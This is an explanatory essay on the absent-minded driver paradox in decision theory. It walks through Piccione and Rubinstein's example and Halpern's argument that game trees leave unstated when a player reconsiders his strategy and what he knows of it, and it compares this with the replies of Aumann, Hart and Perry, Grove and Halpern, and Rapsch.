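# Halpern's claim that the absent-minded driver paradox rests on ambiguous game trees

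## What is the absent-minded driver problem, and why does it look like a paradox?

The absent-minded driver problem is a puzzle in decision theory about a person who may have to make the same choice twice and cannot tell whether he has already made it. He picks the best plan before he sets out and nothing unexpected happens on the way, yet he seems to have a reason to drop the plan when the time comes to carry it out. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised the example while studying how game theory treats forgetful players. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replied that the puzzle depends on assumptions that theorists leave unstated when they diagram such problems.

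### The story and its game tree

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home along a highway. He lives off the second exit, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. At an exit, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He knows this about himself while he is still in the bar, and he has no notebook or other outside aid for keeping count.

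Piccione and Rubinstein suggest thinking of the seventeenth exit, since two exits may seem too few to lose track of. They add that the driver need not have a bad memory in the ordinary sense. He might have a perfect mental picture of every exit and still be unable to work out that this one is the seventeenth.

Game theorists draw such a problem as a game tree, a diagram of every possible sequence of moves with a payoff at each end point. A point where someone has to move is called a node, and the driver's tree has two, one for each exit. At the first node he can exit, for a payoff of 0, or continue to the second node, where exiting gives him 4 and continuing gives him 1. Theorists draw a loop around both nodes to show that he cannot tell them apart, and they call the group an information set.

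A strategy assigns one action, or one lottery over actions, to each information set. The driver has a single information set, so he has only two pure strategies (strategies without randomness): always exit or always continue. He would like to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, but that is not a strategy in this tree because it requires different actions at two nodes in the same information set.

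The driver's condition is an extreme case of imperfect recall, which means that a player forgets something he earlier knew or did. Piccione and Rubinstein define imperfect recall by comparing a player's experience at different nodes, where experience is the sequence of information sets he has met and actions he has taken. With perfect recall, a player has the same experience at every node in an information set. The driver's two exits are in the same information set, but only at the second does his experience include an earlier decision to continue. Unusually, one trip can also pass through the same information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein named this absentmindedness, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) still uses the term for this special kind of imperfect recall.

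Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953. Battigalli (1997) notes that most of the theory of games played over time assumes perfect recall, which theorists tend to regard as part of being rational. But real players often forget things. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, point out that in the middle of a hand of bridge most people no longer remember the complete bidding, even though it can matter a great deal.

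### The driver without dice

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomize. While planning in the bar, he decides to always continue, because that takes him to the motel and earns 1, whereas always exiting takes him off at the first exit and earns 0.

Now he reaches an exit. His plan would take him past both exits, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. If he leaves, he gets 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2. If he stays on, he gets 1, so leaving looks twice as good as the plan he made earlier.

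If the driver concludes that the sensible choice at an exit is to leave, he must also conclude that he would have left at the first one. Since he is still on the road, this must be the first exit, so he should continue. But if continuing is sensible, he is again equally likely to be at either exit, and leaving looks better again. A driver who acts on the first calculation always turns off at the first exit and gets a payoff of 0.

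The problem remains even if the driver can randomize, for example by rolling dice. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to commentators on the example, also reject the suggestion that the trouble comes from denying the driver a randomizing device. They think the paradox is strongest in the pure case, where the driver cannot randomize, because rationality concerns choice from a given set of options, which may not include such a device.

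### The driver with dice

A driver who exits with probability q, making a new random draw at each exit, is using a behavioral strategy. The separate draws are essential because they give him some chance of continuing at the first exit and leaving at the second. If he instead tossed a coin once in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", he would get either 0 or 1, so he could never average more than 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with showing in 1957 that randomizing can beat every pure strategy only in problems with absentmindedness.

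From the bar, the trip ends in the disastrous area with probability q, at home with probability (1 − q)q, and at the motel with probability (1 − q)². The expected payoff is therefore

4q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 2q − 3q².

The expected payoff is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give 1.25, which is still more than the payoff for ending up at the motel.

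At an exit the driver has to allow for where he might be. Let α be the probability he gives to being at the first exit. If he is there, the whole trip still lies ahead and his prospects are the same as in the bar, 1 + 2q − 3q². If he is at the second exit, he gets 4 with probability q and 1 otherwise, which comes to 1 + 3q. Weighting the two cases by α and 1 − α gives the formula that Halpern and Pass use:

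1 + (3 − α)q − 3αq².

The usual way to set α is to count visits to the exits. Suppose the driver makes the trip on 900 nights and exits with probability 1/3 each time he has the chance. He reaches the first exit on all 900 nights, leaves there on 300 of them, and goes on to the second exit on the other 600. That makes 1,500 visits, 900 of them to the first exit, so α = 900/1,500 = 3/5.

With α = 3/5, the expected payoff at an exit becomes 1 + 2.4q − 1.8q². Keeping q = 1/3 gives 1.6, but the best choice, q = 2/3, gives 1.8. So the driver again wants to abandon the plan he made in the bar, this time by doubling his chance of leaving the highway at each exit.

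| Probability of exiting, q | Expected payoff in the bar | Expected payoff at an exit, with α = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 |

The row for q = 1/3 contains a smaller puzzle. Even if the driver changes nothing, the value of the trip seems to rise from 1.33 to 1.6 when he arrives at an exit he was certain to reach. Adam Grove and Halpern wrote a separate paper about this jump. It occurs because the driver arrives at two exits on nights when he passes the first, so an average over arrivals counts those nights twice, and those are exactly the nights on which he avoids the disastrous area.

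The planned q of 1/3 remains best at an exit only if α = 1, that is, if the driver is certain that he is at the first exit. For a general α, the best q is (3 − α)/(6α), or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1, so any doubt pushes it above 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find such certainty unreasonable in someone who knows that he often drives past the first exit, although one part of Halpern's answer has the driver review his plan as if he were there. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider another way of forming beliefs, in which each night carries the same weight however many exits it includes. This gives α = 2/3 and a best q of 7/12, so the driver still wants to switch.

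Acting on this wish would lower his expected payoff. The figure of 1.8 assumes that he followed the old plan up to this point and follows the new one from here on. But a driver who switches at whichever exit he comes to first will exit with probability 2/3 from the start, and as the table shows, this is worth only 1 in the bar, the same as going straight to the motel. He would also want to revise the new plan. Under q = 2/3 he reaches the second exit less often, so α rises to 3/4 and the best q falls to 1/2. If he keeps revising in this way, he approaches q = 5/9, the only strategy that Piccione and Rubinstein call time consistent, meaning that he has no reason to abandon it when he reconsiders on the road. In the bar that strategy is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 from his original plan.

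### Two principles that collide

Economists ordinarily explain why people abandon a plan by saying that their preferences changed or that they learned something new. But the driver values the three endings just as he did in the bar, and he learns nothing by reaching an exit, since he knew he would reach one.

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the conflict to two rules of reasoning, each of which seems harmless on its own. Under the first, a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again when the time comes to act, unless his information or tastes have changed, so the driver keeps to q = 1/3. Under the second, a person should at every moment do whatever maximizes expected payoff given his beliefs at that moment, so the driver switches to q = 2/3. With perfect recall the two rules never conflict, because a strategy that is best at the start remains best throughout.

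Of the two rules, they recommend committing to the plan that is best in the bar, which they call "obviously the normative rule of behavior". But they have no settled account of where the reasoning at the exit goes wrong. One possibility they raise is that maximizing expected payoff may not apply here in its usual form. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of decision, the states of the world that a person is uncertain about do not depend on what he does. The state "I am at the second exit" does depend on what the driver does, because he can be there only if he chose to continue at the first exit, using the rule he is now reconsidering.

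### What Piccione and Rubinstein wanted to show

It would be easy to take all this as an attack on rational choice. Piccione and Rubinstein describe their aim more modestly in their reply: they wanted to show that the standard model of a decision problem is ambiguous once the decision maker can forget. The driver was not even the center of their paper, they insist, though they had expected him to get most of the attention. They list four questions that the usual reading of the model does not answer:

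1. Which decisions can the person make, and can he also decide when to decide?
2. Is there a planning stage, or does he make decisions only when he acts?
3. Can he change his strategy while carrying it out, and having changed it, can he change it again?
4. Can he use random devices?

With perfect recall, the answers don't affect what a rational person should do, so nobody had needed to give them, but they matter a great deal for the driver. If he can't randomize, the best expected payoff he can plan for is 1 instead of 4/3. If there is no planning stage, he has no earlier decision to contradict. The third question bears most directly on the switch to q = 2/3, which is worth 1.8 only if the driver can change his strategy now and can count on following the new one if he comes to another exit.

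Halpern and the economists Piccione and Rubinstein agree that the game tree is an incomplete description of the driver's situation. Piccione and Rubinstein say that Halpern's paper is the only published response that tries to enrich the model to deal explicitly with what the tree leaves out. But they are not surprised that the paradox vanishes once someone adds specific assumptions, and they point out that different scholars add different ones. They doubt that theory can single out a correct answer, and say they are "still confused" about how to resolve the paradox. Halpern is more confident that careful modeling removes the inconsistency.

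Piccione and Rubinstein (1994) first circulated their article as a working paper at Tel Aviv University. Halpern (1996) published the first version of his answer, *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*, in the proceedings of a conference on rationality and knowledge held in the Netherlands that March. The same volume included an early version of *The Absent-Minded Driver*, in which Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is any paradox. In July 1997 the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published a symposium on the debate. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists nine contributions to it, beginning with Piccione and Rubinstein's original article and ending with their reply.

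Halpern claims that a game tree does not specify when the driver may reconsider his strategy or whether he knows which strategy he is following. He argues that once the modeler specifies both, the apparent inconsistency between the driver's reasoning at the bar and on the highway disappears.

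## Does the driver have a reason to change his plan when he reaches an exit?

The driver wants to change q from 1/3 to 2/3 because he may already have passed the first exit. If he could rule that out, he would have no reason to change his plan. Halpern bases a notion of time consistency on this fact, so much of his argument depends on whether a driver can sensibly review his plan as if he had just arrived at the first exit.

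Piccione and Rubinstein say the first part of Halpern's paper reviews four types of time consistency, and they single out gt-consistency as one of his innovations. Under gt-consistency, a player who reviews his strategy at an information set treats the review as taking place at the first node he reaches in that set. The strategy is gt-consistent if he then finds no better one.

### Reviewing the plan as if at the first exit

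To apply the test, one first finds the nodes where a player can enter the information set. Halpern and Pass credit Halpern with the term "upper frontier" for these nodes, which are the ones that no other node in the set precedes. Without absentmindedness, the upper frontier is the whole set. With absentmindedness, a path can pass through more than one node in the set, and the upper frontier excludes the later ones. The driver can reach the second exit only through the first, so his upper frontier contains only the first exit.

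The player then compares his strategy with every other strategy he could follow from the upper frontier onward. For the driver, this means setting α = 1. The formula for his expected payoff at an exit is then the same as it was at the bar, so he keeps q = 1/3.

A driver without dice also keeps his plan, since leaving looked better to him only because he might have been at the second exit.

No strategy other than q = 1/3 passes the test. A driver following q = 5/9, which passes Piccione and Rubinstein's version, would still do better to switch to 1/3. So the driver's best plan is also his only gt-consistent plan.

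Halpern extends this match to a class of problems he calls problems of partial recall. Piccione and Rubinstein report his result that, in these problems, the strategies that are optimal at the planning stage are exactly the time-consistent ones, provided that the player's beliefs are concentrated on the upper frontier. The match holds for the driver because he is certain to reach the first exit and makes no choices before it, so planning in the bar and reviewing the plan at the first exit are the same problem.

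The class cannot include every forgetful player. In the match-nature game, Piccione and Rubinstein's second example, the player wants to abandon his best plan at a point where he knows exactly where he is, so telling him to reason as if he were at the first node makes no difference.

### Where he is and when he reviews

Piccione and Rubinstein find it hard to make sense of the assumption that the driver believes he is at the first exit. The earlier example supports their doubt, because over its 900 nights he would be wrong on 600 of his 1,500 visits to an exit.

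They suggest one way he might come to believe that he is at the first exit. He notices that he wants to change his plan. If he had already passed an exit, he would have wanted to change the plan there and would have done so. Since he is still following the old plan, this must be the first exit. But they object that if he learns something from wanting to change the plan, he should also learn something from not wanting to. If he reviews the plan and is happy with it, he may well have been happy with it at an earlier exit too, so they ask why he should rule out being at the second.

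I think this objection succeeds against the belief, because the reasoning undoes itself.

Wanting to change his plan convinces the driver that α = 1. With α = 1 he no longer wants to change, so he loses his only evidence that α = 1. He then goes back to α = 3/5 and wants to change again, which is the same cycle that the driver without dice went through.

When Piccione and Rubinstein classify the symposium papers, however, they describe gt-consistency differently, saying that the driver replans only the first time he reaches the information set. This rule does not require him to believe anything false, but it seems impossible to follow, because he cannot tell the exits apart.

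The driver may not need to change his plan. Halpern and Pass point out that if arriving at an exit prompts a review, he reviews either at every exit or at none, so if he reviews at all, he first does so at the first exit. Any new strategy he would adopt therefore takes effect from there, where q = 1/3 is best. If he reviews again at the second exit, he makes the same comparison and changes nothing.

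In their earlier paper, Halpern and Pass also avoid the false belief by changing what the probabilities measure. Piccione and Rubinstein use the probability that the driver is at each exit, so their probabilities must add up to 1, whereas Halpern and Pass use the probability that he reaches each exit during the trip. Under the best plan, these probabilities are 1 and 2/3, which add up to more than 1 because he can reach both exits. Halpern and Pass then calculate his expected payoff from the upper frontier, which counts each trip once, and q = 1/3 remains best.

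Piccione and Rubinstein challenge this defense with a thought experiment. At each exit, a computer program works out the rational strategy for the driver. He can type Y to carry out the result, or N to replace the program with one that uses some other fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program recommends q = 1/3 and the replacement uses q = 2/3. If the driver assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, typing Y is worth 1.6 to him and typing N is worth 1.8.

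But he would have faced the same question at the first exit, with the same information. If N is the right reply now, it was also right then, and a driver who always types N averages only 1. The disagreement is over whether he may hold his earlier reply fixed while he changes the present one. Piccione and Rubinstein note that only q = 5/9 passes their test against every possible replacement. They don't conclude that 5/9 is correct, since it fails other tests that are easy to find.

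Holding the past fixed makes sense if opportunities to reconsider are rare. In their later paper, Halpern and Pass model this by letting chance decide at each exit whether the driver may reconsider. He can do so at most once per trip, and if he changes his strategy, he remembers the new one.

Suppose the driver gets an opportunity to change his plan at one exit in a hundred. Over 900 nights he gets about nine opportunities at the first exit and six at the second. If he keeps q = 1/3 on those 15 trips, his total payoff is 24. If he switches to q = 2/3, he loses 3 on the first-exit trips and gains 6 on the second-exit trips, for a total of 27. The 1.8 is now a real average over 15 separate trips.

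He could foresee all this in the bar. If chances to reconsider are very rare, his best plan is to exit with probability close to 1/3 ordinarily and close to 2/3 when he gets such a chance. Halpern and Pass conclude that there is no time inconsistency, because the switch is part of the plan. They also think their assumptions about reconsideration match those implicit in Piccione and Rubinstein's argument.

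Gt-consistency is much easier to defend as a rule about timing than as a belief about location, but that defense works only if the driver reviews his plan whenever he reaches an exit. If he reviews it rarely and at random, he should use q = 2/3 during a review. The original story does not specify which kind of driver he is.

### What the trip is worth on the road

Even if the driver never considers switching, the value of the game still rises from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 at an exit. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, argue that the expected value of a game in mid-play, on which Piccione and Rubinstein's argument depends, is not well defined when a player is absentminded. In their example, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair offer for the game in the bar, but would refuse the same sum to quit at an exit.

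Grove and Halpern assign probabilities to pairs, each made up of a way the trip can end and an exit the driver reaches along the way. A trip that ends in the disastrous area contributes one pair, because the driver reaches only the first exit. A trip that ends at home or at the motel contributes two. One can either give each pair the full probability of its trip and then rescale so the total is 1, or divide each trip's probability among its pairs.

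| Where the trip ends | Payoff | Exits visited | Weight if each trip's probability is divided among its visits | Weight if every visit counts in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Home | 4 | 2 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel | 1 | 2 | 4/9 | 8/15 |
| Expected payoff | | | 4/3 | 8/5 |

Full counting gives the three endings weights of 1/3, 4/9 and 8/9, which add up to 5/3. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the last column, and the expected payoff is 4 × 4/15 + 8/15 = 1.6. Divided counting gives 1/9 to each of the two visits on a trip home and 2/9 to each of the two on a trip to the motel. The totals for the three endings are then the same as in the bar, so the expected payoff is still 4 × 2/9 + 4/9 = 4/3.

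Divided counting gives the first exit a total weight of 1/3 + 1/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and half of that weight belongs to trips that end in the disastrous area. Oddly, a driver who reasoned this way would have to say that, if he is at the first exit, he has a one-half chance of turning off there, although he is about to use dice that make him turn off with probability 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein's alternative way of forming beliefs also gives the first exit 2/3, but they combine it with the true odds of the dice, so the expected payoff is 14/9 instead of 4/3.

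Full counting is consistent with the dice, but its value of 1.6 is a poor guide to what the driver should accept for the whole trip. Suppose someone at every exit offers him 1.5 to end the trip there. If he always refuses because he values the game at 1.6, he averages 4/3. If he always accepts, he collects 1.5 once, at the first exit.

Grove and Halpern compare the value of one fixed strategy before and during the trip. They do not try to determine whether the driver should switch to another, but their result removes one apparent reason for switching, the rise in the strategy's value.

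### The forgetful passenger

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, isolate the shift in probability by replacing the driver with a passenger who has no control over the car. The route has two intersections that he cannot tell apart, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. The car turns off at each with probability 1/2, so at the start he assigns probability 1/4 to the car passing both.

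When the driver is at an intersection, his probability of passing both turnoffs is 1/3. The car always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second half the time, so he gives probability 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second. The car has a 1/4 chance of passing both turnoffs from the first intersection and a 1/2 chance of passing the remaining one from the second, which gives 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. He was certain from the start that he would reach an intersection, so he learns nothing by arriving at one.

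Now someone offers the passenger a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both intersections. The ticket has an expected loss of $5 at the start and an expected gain of $3.33 at an intersection, so he should refuse it at the start and buy it at every intersection. Half the time he buys one losing ticket, a quarter of the time he buys two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time he buys two winning ones. His average profit is $5 per trip.

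Full counting is right for him because he buys a ticket at each visit. He holds two winning tickets on trips where the car passes both intersections, and a price based on the original 1/4 would not account for the second ticket. The driver who considers selling his whole trip is in a different position because he can make that deal only once.

A similar shift can occur without absentmindedness. Aumann and colleagues give a second example in which a passenger's probability of reaching a certain destination is 1/3 at the start and is sure to become 1/2 later, although no trip passes through the same information set twice. These numbers can arise with three equally likely roads, A, B and C. Road A passes a church, road B passes a mill, and road C passes a church and then a mill. A passenger who sees a church gives C a probability of 1/2. He does the same when he sees a mill, if he has forgotten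 whether he passed a church. Every road passes at least one landmark, so his probability for C is sure to change to 1/2 during the trip.

Aumann and colleagues argue that the passenger has no reason to abandon his plan. His best initial plan is to refuse the ticket at the start and buy one at each intersection, and buying is still best when he reaches an intersection. His odds change on the way, but he can allow for that before he sets out.

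## What does a game tree leave unsaid about what the player knows?

When the driver works out that α = 3/5, he relies on knowing that he exits with probability 1/3. When he considers raising that probability to 2/3, he counts on following the new strategy at the next exit too. Both steps depend on what he knows about his own strategy, which a game tree cannot represent because it shows only which nodes he cannot tell apart.

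The second half of Halpern's 1997 paper deals with this gap. Piccione and Rubinstein had already written that partial recall of a strategy would need "new analytical frameworks". Halpern took one from computer science, where researchers use it to describe systems of machines that each hold only part of the information. He restates the argument in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (2003), where he says his description of the framework comes almost verbatim from the 1997 paper. His example is the match-nature game, which involves forgetting but no absentmindedness.

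### The match-nature game

Chance moves left or right with equal probability. The player sees the move and either stops, for a payoff of 2, or continues. If he continues, he forgets which way chance moved and then has to choose left or right himself. He does best by matching chance's move.

| Chance's move | Stop | Continue, then left | Continue, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
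| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The player makes his second choice in a single information set, so his strategy must specify the same direction whichever way chance moved. His best strategy is to stop if chance moves left, and to continue and choose right if chance moves right. This earns 2 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 3. If he instead continues only after a left move and then chooses left, he averages 2.5.

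Suppose he has adopted the best strategy and chance moves left. He plans to stop for a payoff of 2, but he can see that continuing and choosing left would give him 3. Unlike the driver, he knows where he is, so a doubtful value of α can't explain his wish to switch.

Halpern argues that the answer depends on whether the player will remember having switched. If he will, he gets 3 after a left move and 4 after a right move, an average of 3.5, which is the best a player with perfect memory could do. At the second choice, he can work out which way chance moved by checking which strategy he is following, since he switches to the new one only if chance moved left. He can tell the two nodes apart, so the loop around them misrepresents what he knows.

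If he forgets the switch, he continues after the left move, then returns to his original strategy and chooses right. He gets −6 instead of the 2 he would have got by stopping, so he has no reason to switch.

Someone could remember a new strategy but not the event that led him to adopt it. Piccione and Rubinstein offer a plausible case in which an officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send an order to fire. Similarly, a person might forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion he drew from it.

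However, an artillery crew that knows which order goes with which position can work out the position from the order. The positions remain in one information set only if the player follows the instruction he remembers without asking why he has it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) allows for this by tying information sets to the information that players "take into consideration" when they act. But a loop around two nodes looks the same whether the player lacks a piece of information or merely ignores it.

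### Building information sets from local states

Halpern's alternative starts with the player's local state, which contains all the information he has access to at a given moment. In poker it might include his cards, the bets so far and whatever he knows about the other players' strategies. A forgetful player's local state omits the bets he no longer remembers.

The environment state covers everything relevant outside the players' minds. For a game, it can be the sequence of moves so far, with the payoffs added at the end, so it corresponds to a node in the tree. A run is one complete history, which gives the environment state and every player's local state at each time. A point is a run together with a time, such as the moment when the driver reaches the second exit on a trip that ends at home. The system is the set of all possible runs.

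Player i cannot distinguish the points (r, m) and (r′, m′) exactly when he has the same local state at both, written rᵢ(m) = rᵢ′(m′), where rᵢ(m) is his local state at time m in run r. He knows something at a point if it is true at every point he cannot distinguish from that one. A protocol assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each local state, so it serves as a strategy.

With these definitions, the modeler derives information sets from the local states instead of drawing them by hand. In the match-nature game, if the player's local state at the second choice records only that he continued, it is the same whichever way chance moved, and the derivation gives the original loop. If it also records his current strategy, and he switches strategies after chance moves left, the two local states differ and the loop disappears. Halpern adds that switching strategies should then count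 as an action in the game.

A modeler who uses the old information sets as local states will get a model that contains no more about strategies than the tree did. But anyone who writes down local states has to decide whether the player may switch strategies and whether he keeps track of his current one. Halpern concludes: "Whatever the answer to the question, there will be no time inconsistency."

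### The driver's local states

Halpern makes that statement about the match-nature game. Applying his reasoning to the absent-minded driver gives three cases, depending on whether the driver can change his strategy and, if so, whether he remembers the change.

| The driver's strategy | Local state at the first exit | Local state at the second exit | Best expected payoff, judged from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
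| Fixed | At an exit, following the plan from the bar | The same | 4/3 |
| Changeable and remembered | At an exit, strategy is "continue" | At an exit, strategy is "exit" | 4 |
| Changeable and forgotten | At an exit, remembering only the plan from the bar | The same | 4/3 |

If the strategy is fixed, the driver cannot switch, so the comparison between 1.8 and 1.6 does not apply. He exits with probability 1/3 at each exit, for an average payoff of 4/3.

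This may not satisfy Piccione and Rubinstein. A plan fails their test of time consistency if some other strategy for the rest of the trip would have a higher expected payoff, and they say the test does not rest on a model of how people decide at an information set. The plan q = 1/3 still fails, although this doesn't affect what this driver does.

A driver who can change his strategy and remember the change does not need to randomize. He leaves the bar with the strategy "continue". At the first exit he drives on and changes his strategy to "exit". At the second he finds that his strategy is "exit", turns off and gets home, for a payoff of 4. Remembering his strategy lets him work out that he has passed the first exit. But in the story he cannot remember whether he has passed an exit, so this driver is no longer absentminded.

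Remembering also undermines the case for switching to 2/3. Suppose a driver reviews his plan so rarely that α = 3/5 is correct when he does. If he will remember the review, he can drive on now and leave at any next exit. With probability 3/5 he is at the first exit and will get home, and with probability 2/5 he is at the second and will end up at the motel. His expected payoff is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 1.8 for switching to 2/3.

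Switching to 2/3 is best only for a driver who carries his new strategy to the next exit but cannot tell when he gets there that he adopted it at an earlier one. Halpern and Pass build this limitation into their model of rare reconsideration, in which the driver knows that he is having, or has already had, a chance to reconsider, but cannot tell which. The original game tree does not specify this particular kind of forgetting.

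In the third case, the driver forgets any change by the next exit and goes back to the plan he made in the bar. He can therefore change only his present action, which is all that Aumann, Hart and Perry think he can ever change. If he can use dice and exits with probability 1/3 everywhere else, leaving now and driving on are both worth 1.6. He gains nothing by changing his present action, so Halpern's statement holds in this case.

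If the driver cannot randomize, the third case is harder for Halpern. At an exit, leaving looks worth 2 to the driver and continuing looks worth 1, as in the original puzzle. Halpern and Pass call switching "meaningless" for a player who will not remember it. They are right about the match-nature game, because the new strategy helps only if the player also follows it at his second choice. But the driver only has to exit once, and after that he has no further choice for which he would need to remember the switch.

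Halpern's framework allows a reply. The driver has the same local state at both exits, so any protocol has him do the same thing at both. If his protocol is to change his mind and leave, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0, so he should drive on. But this argument compares complete protocols, as he did in the bar. If he takes his earlier behavior as given and asks only what to do now, leaving still looks better, with an expected payoff of 2 rather than 1.

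The local states specify what the driver knows, but not which of these comparisons he should make. Halpern's statement therefore needs an added rule for reviewing strategies before it applies to a driver who cannot randomize. Gt-consistency, from the first half of his paper, is one such rule.

### Committing to a strategy and revising it

Halpern and Pass point out that a player with perfect recall doesn't need to remember his strategy, at least when he is the only player. He could work out the best strategy again at each information set and follow it from there. If several were equally good, he could pick any of them.

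With imperfect recall, it matters whether a player has more than one best strategy. Halpern and Pass make the match-nature game symmetric. If the player continues, he gets 3 for matching chance's move and −6 for failing to match it, and if he stops, he still gets 2. He now has two best strategies, each averaging 2.5. He can continue only when chance moves left and then choose left, or continue only when chance moves right and then choose right.

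Suppose he picks one, continues, and then forgets which one he picked. Working out the best strategy again doesn't help, because he finds the same tie. If he guesses, he averages −1.5 from that point, so Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent player might always stop and accept 2. Forgetting his strategy then loses him half a point, even though he remembers the rules perfectly.

If the driver can randomize, his only optimal plan is to leave the highway with probability q = 1/3 at each exit, so even if he forgets what he decided in the bar, he can work it out again when he reaches an exit.

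Halpern and Pass use this distinction between knowing and not knowing one's strategy to rework sequential equilibrium, a standard concept that David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. Sequential equilibrium requires players to choose well at every information set, including those they do not expect to reach. For forgetful players, Halpern and Pass separate strategies that a player commits to before play from strategies he may revise during it.

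A player who commits in advance may compare his strategy only with others that respect the information sets. Suppose that in the original match-nature game he considers continuing after nature moves left. He cannot also switch his second choice from right to left, because that would change what he does after nature moves right as well. Continuing would therefore lead to −6, so he keeps the plan worth 3.

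This test is too lenient when applied to one information set at a time, because the plan worth 2.5 also passes. Under that plan he stops after a move to the right, and if he continued instead, he would choose left and get −2. Halpern and Pass therefore let him consider changes at several information sets together. He can then replace the whole plan, and only the plan worth 3 passes.

They admit that this restriction looks strange to a player in the middle of the game. A player who has seen chance move left knows that he will not reach the node that follows a right move, so he seems to have no reason to care what his strategy does there. To allow for revision during play, they use the same model as for the driver, in which the player gets a chance to reconsider with small probability ε.

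In the match-nature game, suppose the player can reconsider only at his first choice. If nature moves left, he ordinarily stops, but if he gets the chance to reconsider, he continues and then chooses left. His expected payoff is 3 + ε/2, and he can plan this before play begins. Because he remembers reconsidering, the nodes that follow have their own information sets.

Halpern and Pass conclude that letting the player reconsider means analyzing "a different but related game". This defends the player against the charge of inconsistency, since each strategy is best in its own game. But they also concede much of what Piccione and Rubinstein wanted. Piccione and Rubinstein wrote in their original article that a complete model of the match-nature game should specify whether the player can choose when to decide, and how much his first observations can influence his later choice.

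### The driver's situation and the formal model

The match-nature player and the driver forget in different ways. *Conditional Recall* cites a 1999 result by Klaus Ritzberger that splits perfect recall into three requirements. A player must remember his own actions, remember whatever he once knew, and be clear about the order of past, present and future. The match-nature player forgets something he knew. The driver also lacks a clear order of past and present, because his only information set comes both before and after itself.

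Some formal theories exclude the usual drawing of the driver's problem, in which a play can pass through the same information set twice. In *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, Rapsch (2025) generalizes game trees to stochastic extensive forms, in which a random scenario determines the tree and the players may have only partial information about the scenario. Rapsch proves that no play in such a form can pass through the same information set twice, and calls this the Heraclitus property.

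Rapsch separates the phenomenon, a driver who cannot tell two exits apart, from the formal model someone uses to describe it. In Rapsch's view, the driver's story makes sense, and the paradoxical conclusions come from the model, not from a lack of generality in the theory. Rapsch had already drawn this distinction in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024).

To show that the theory can describe the driver, Rapsch formalizes a version that the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in the 1997 symposium. Two agents take the driver's place. The random scenario determines which agent is at the first exit, and neither finds out. If the agent at the first exit leaves, the trip ends in the disastrous area. If he continues, the other agent chooses between home and the motel. Each agent has a private random signal instead of dice. Since each acts at most once, neither has an earlier choice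 to forget, and Rapsch proves that this version is a valid stochastic extensive form with perfect recall.

Halpern also blames the usual model, but he keeps a single driver and lets him have the same local state twice in one run. Rapsch's version departs further from the original story because each agent controls only his own probability of leaving. No agent can therefore adopt q = 2/3 for both exits, which is the change that tempts Piccione and Rubinstein's driver.

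## How does Halpern's answer compare with those of Aumann, Hart and Perry and the others?

Aumann, Hart and Perry let a single driver decide at an exit only what to do there, much as Rapsch limits each of two agents. Halpern instead lets the driver replace his whole strategy, and asks when the driver does so and whether he will remember the change.

### Choosing one action at a time

Aumann and colleagues accept that the driver has different things to consider at an exit than in the bar, but they deny that this makes him inconsistent. They assume that he controls only his action at the exit where he is, and that he knows whatever reasoning holds there also holds at the other exit. They also say, in a passage that Piccione and Rubinstein quote, that because he is absentminded, "coordination can take place only before he starts out".

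The argument for switching to q = 2/3 breaks the first assumption, because it applies the driver's new strategy at the next exit too. If he controls only his present action, he must take his behavior at the other exit as given. But he knows that he will reason the same way there. He therefore needs an action-optimal strategy, which is one that he has no reason to depart from at one exit if he follows it at the other.

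Suppose he exits with probability 1/3 at the other exit, so α = 3/5. If he leaves now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he drives on from the first exit, he reaches the second and follows his plan there, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he drives on from the second, he gets 1. Driving on is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving.

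Since the two actions are equally good, any random choice between them is also worth 1.6, and the driver loses nothing by randomizing as planned or by leaving for certain. But if leaving for certain were right at this exit, it would also be right at the other, and a driver who expects to leave at the other exit does better to drive on at this one.

No other strategy passes. If the driver exits with probability q elsewhere, leaving now is better than driving on by

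(2 − 6q)/(2 − q).

This is positive when q is below 1/3 and negative when q is above it. The numerator is also the slope of the expected payoff he calculates in the bar, 1 + 2q − 3q². At the exit, he is therefore testing whether a small change in q would have improved the original plan, and for the best plan it never would. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues say that, in general, the decision that is best when planning is also best when acting.

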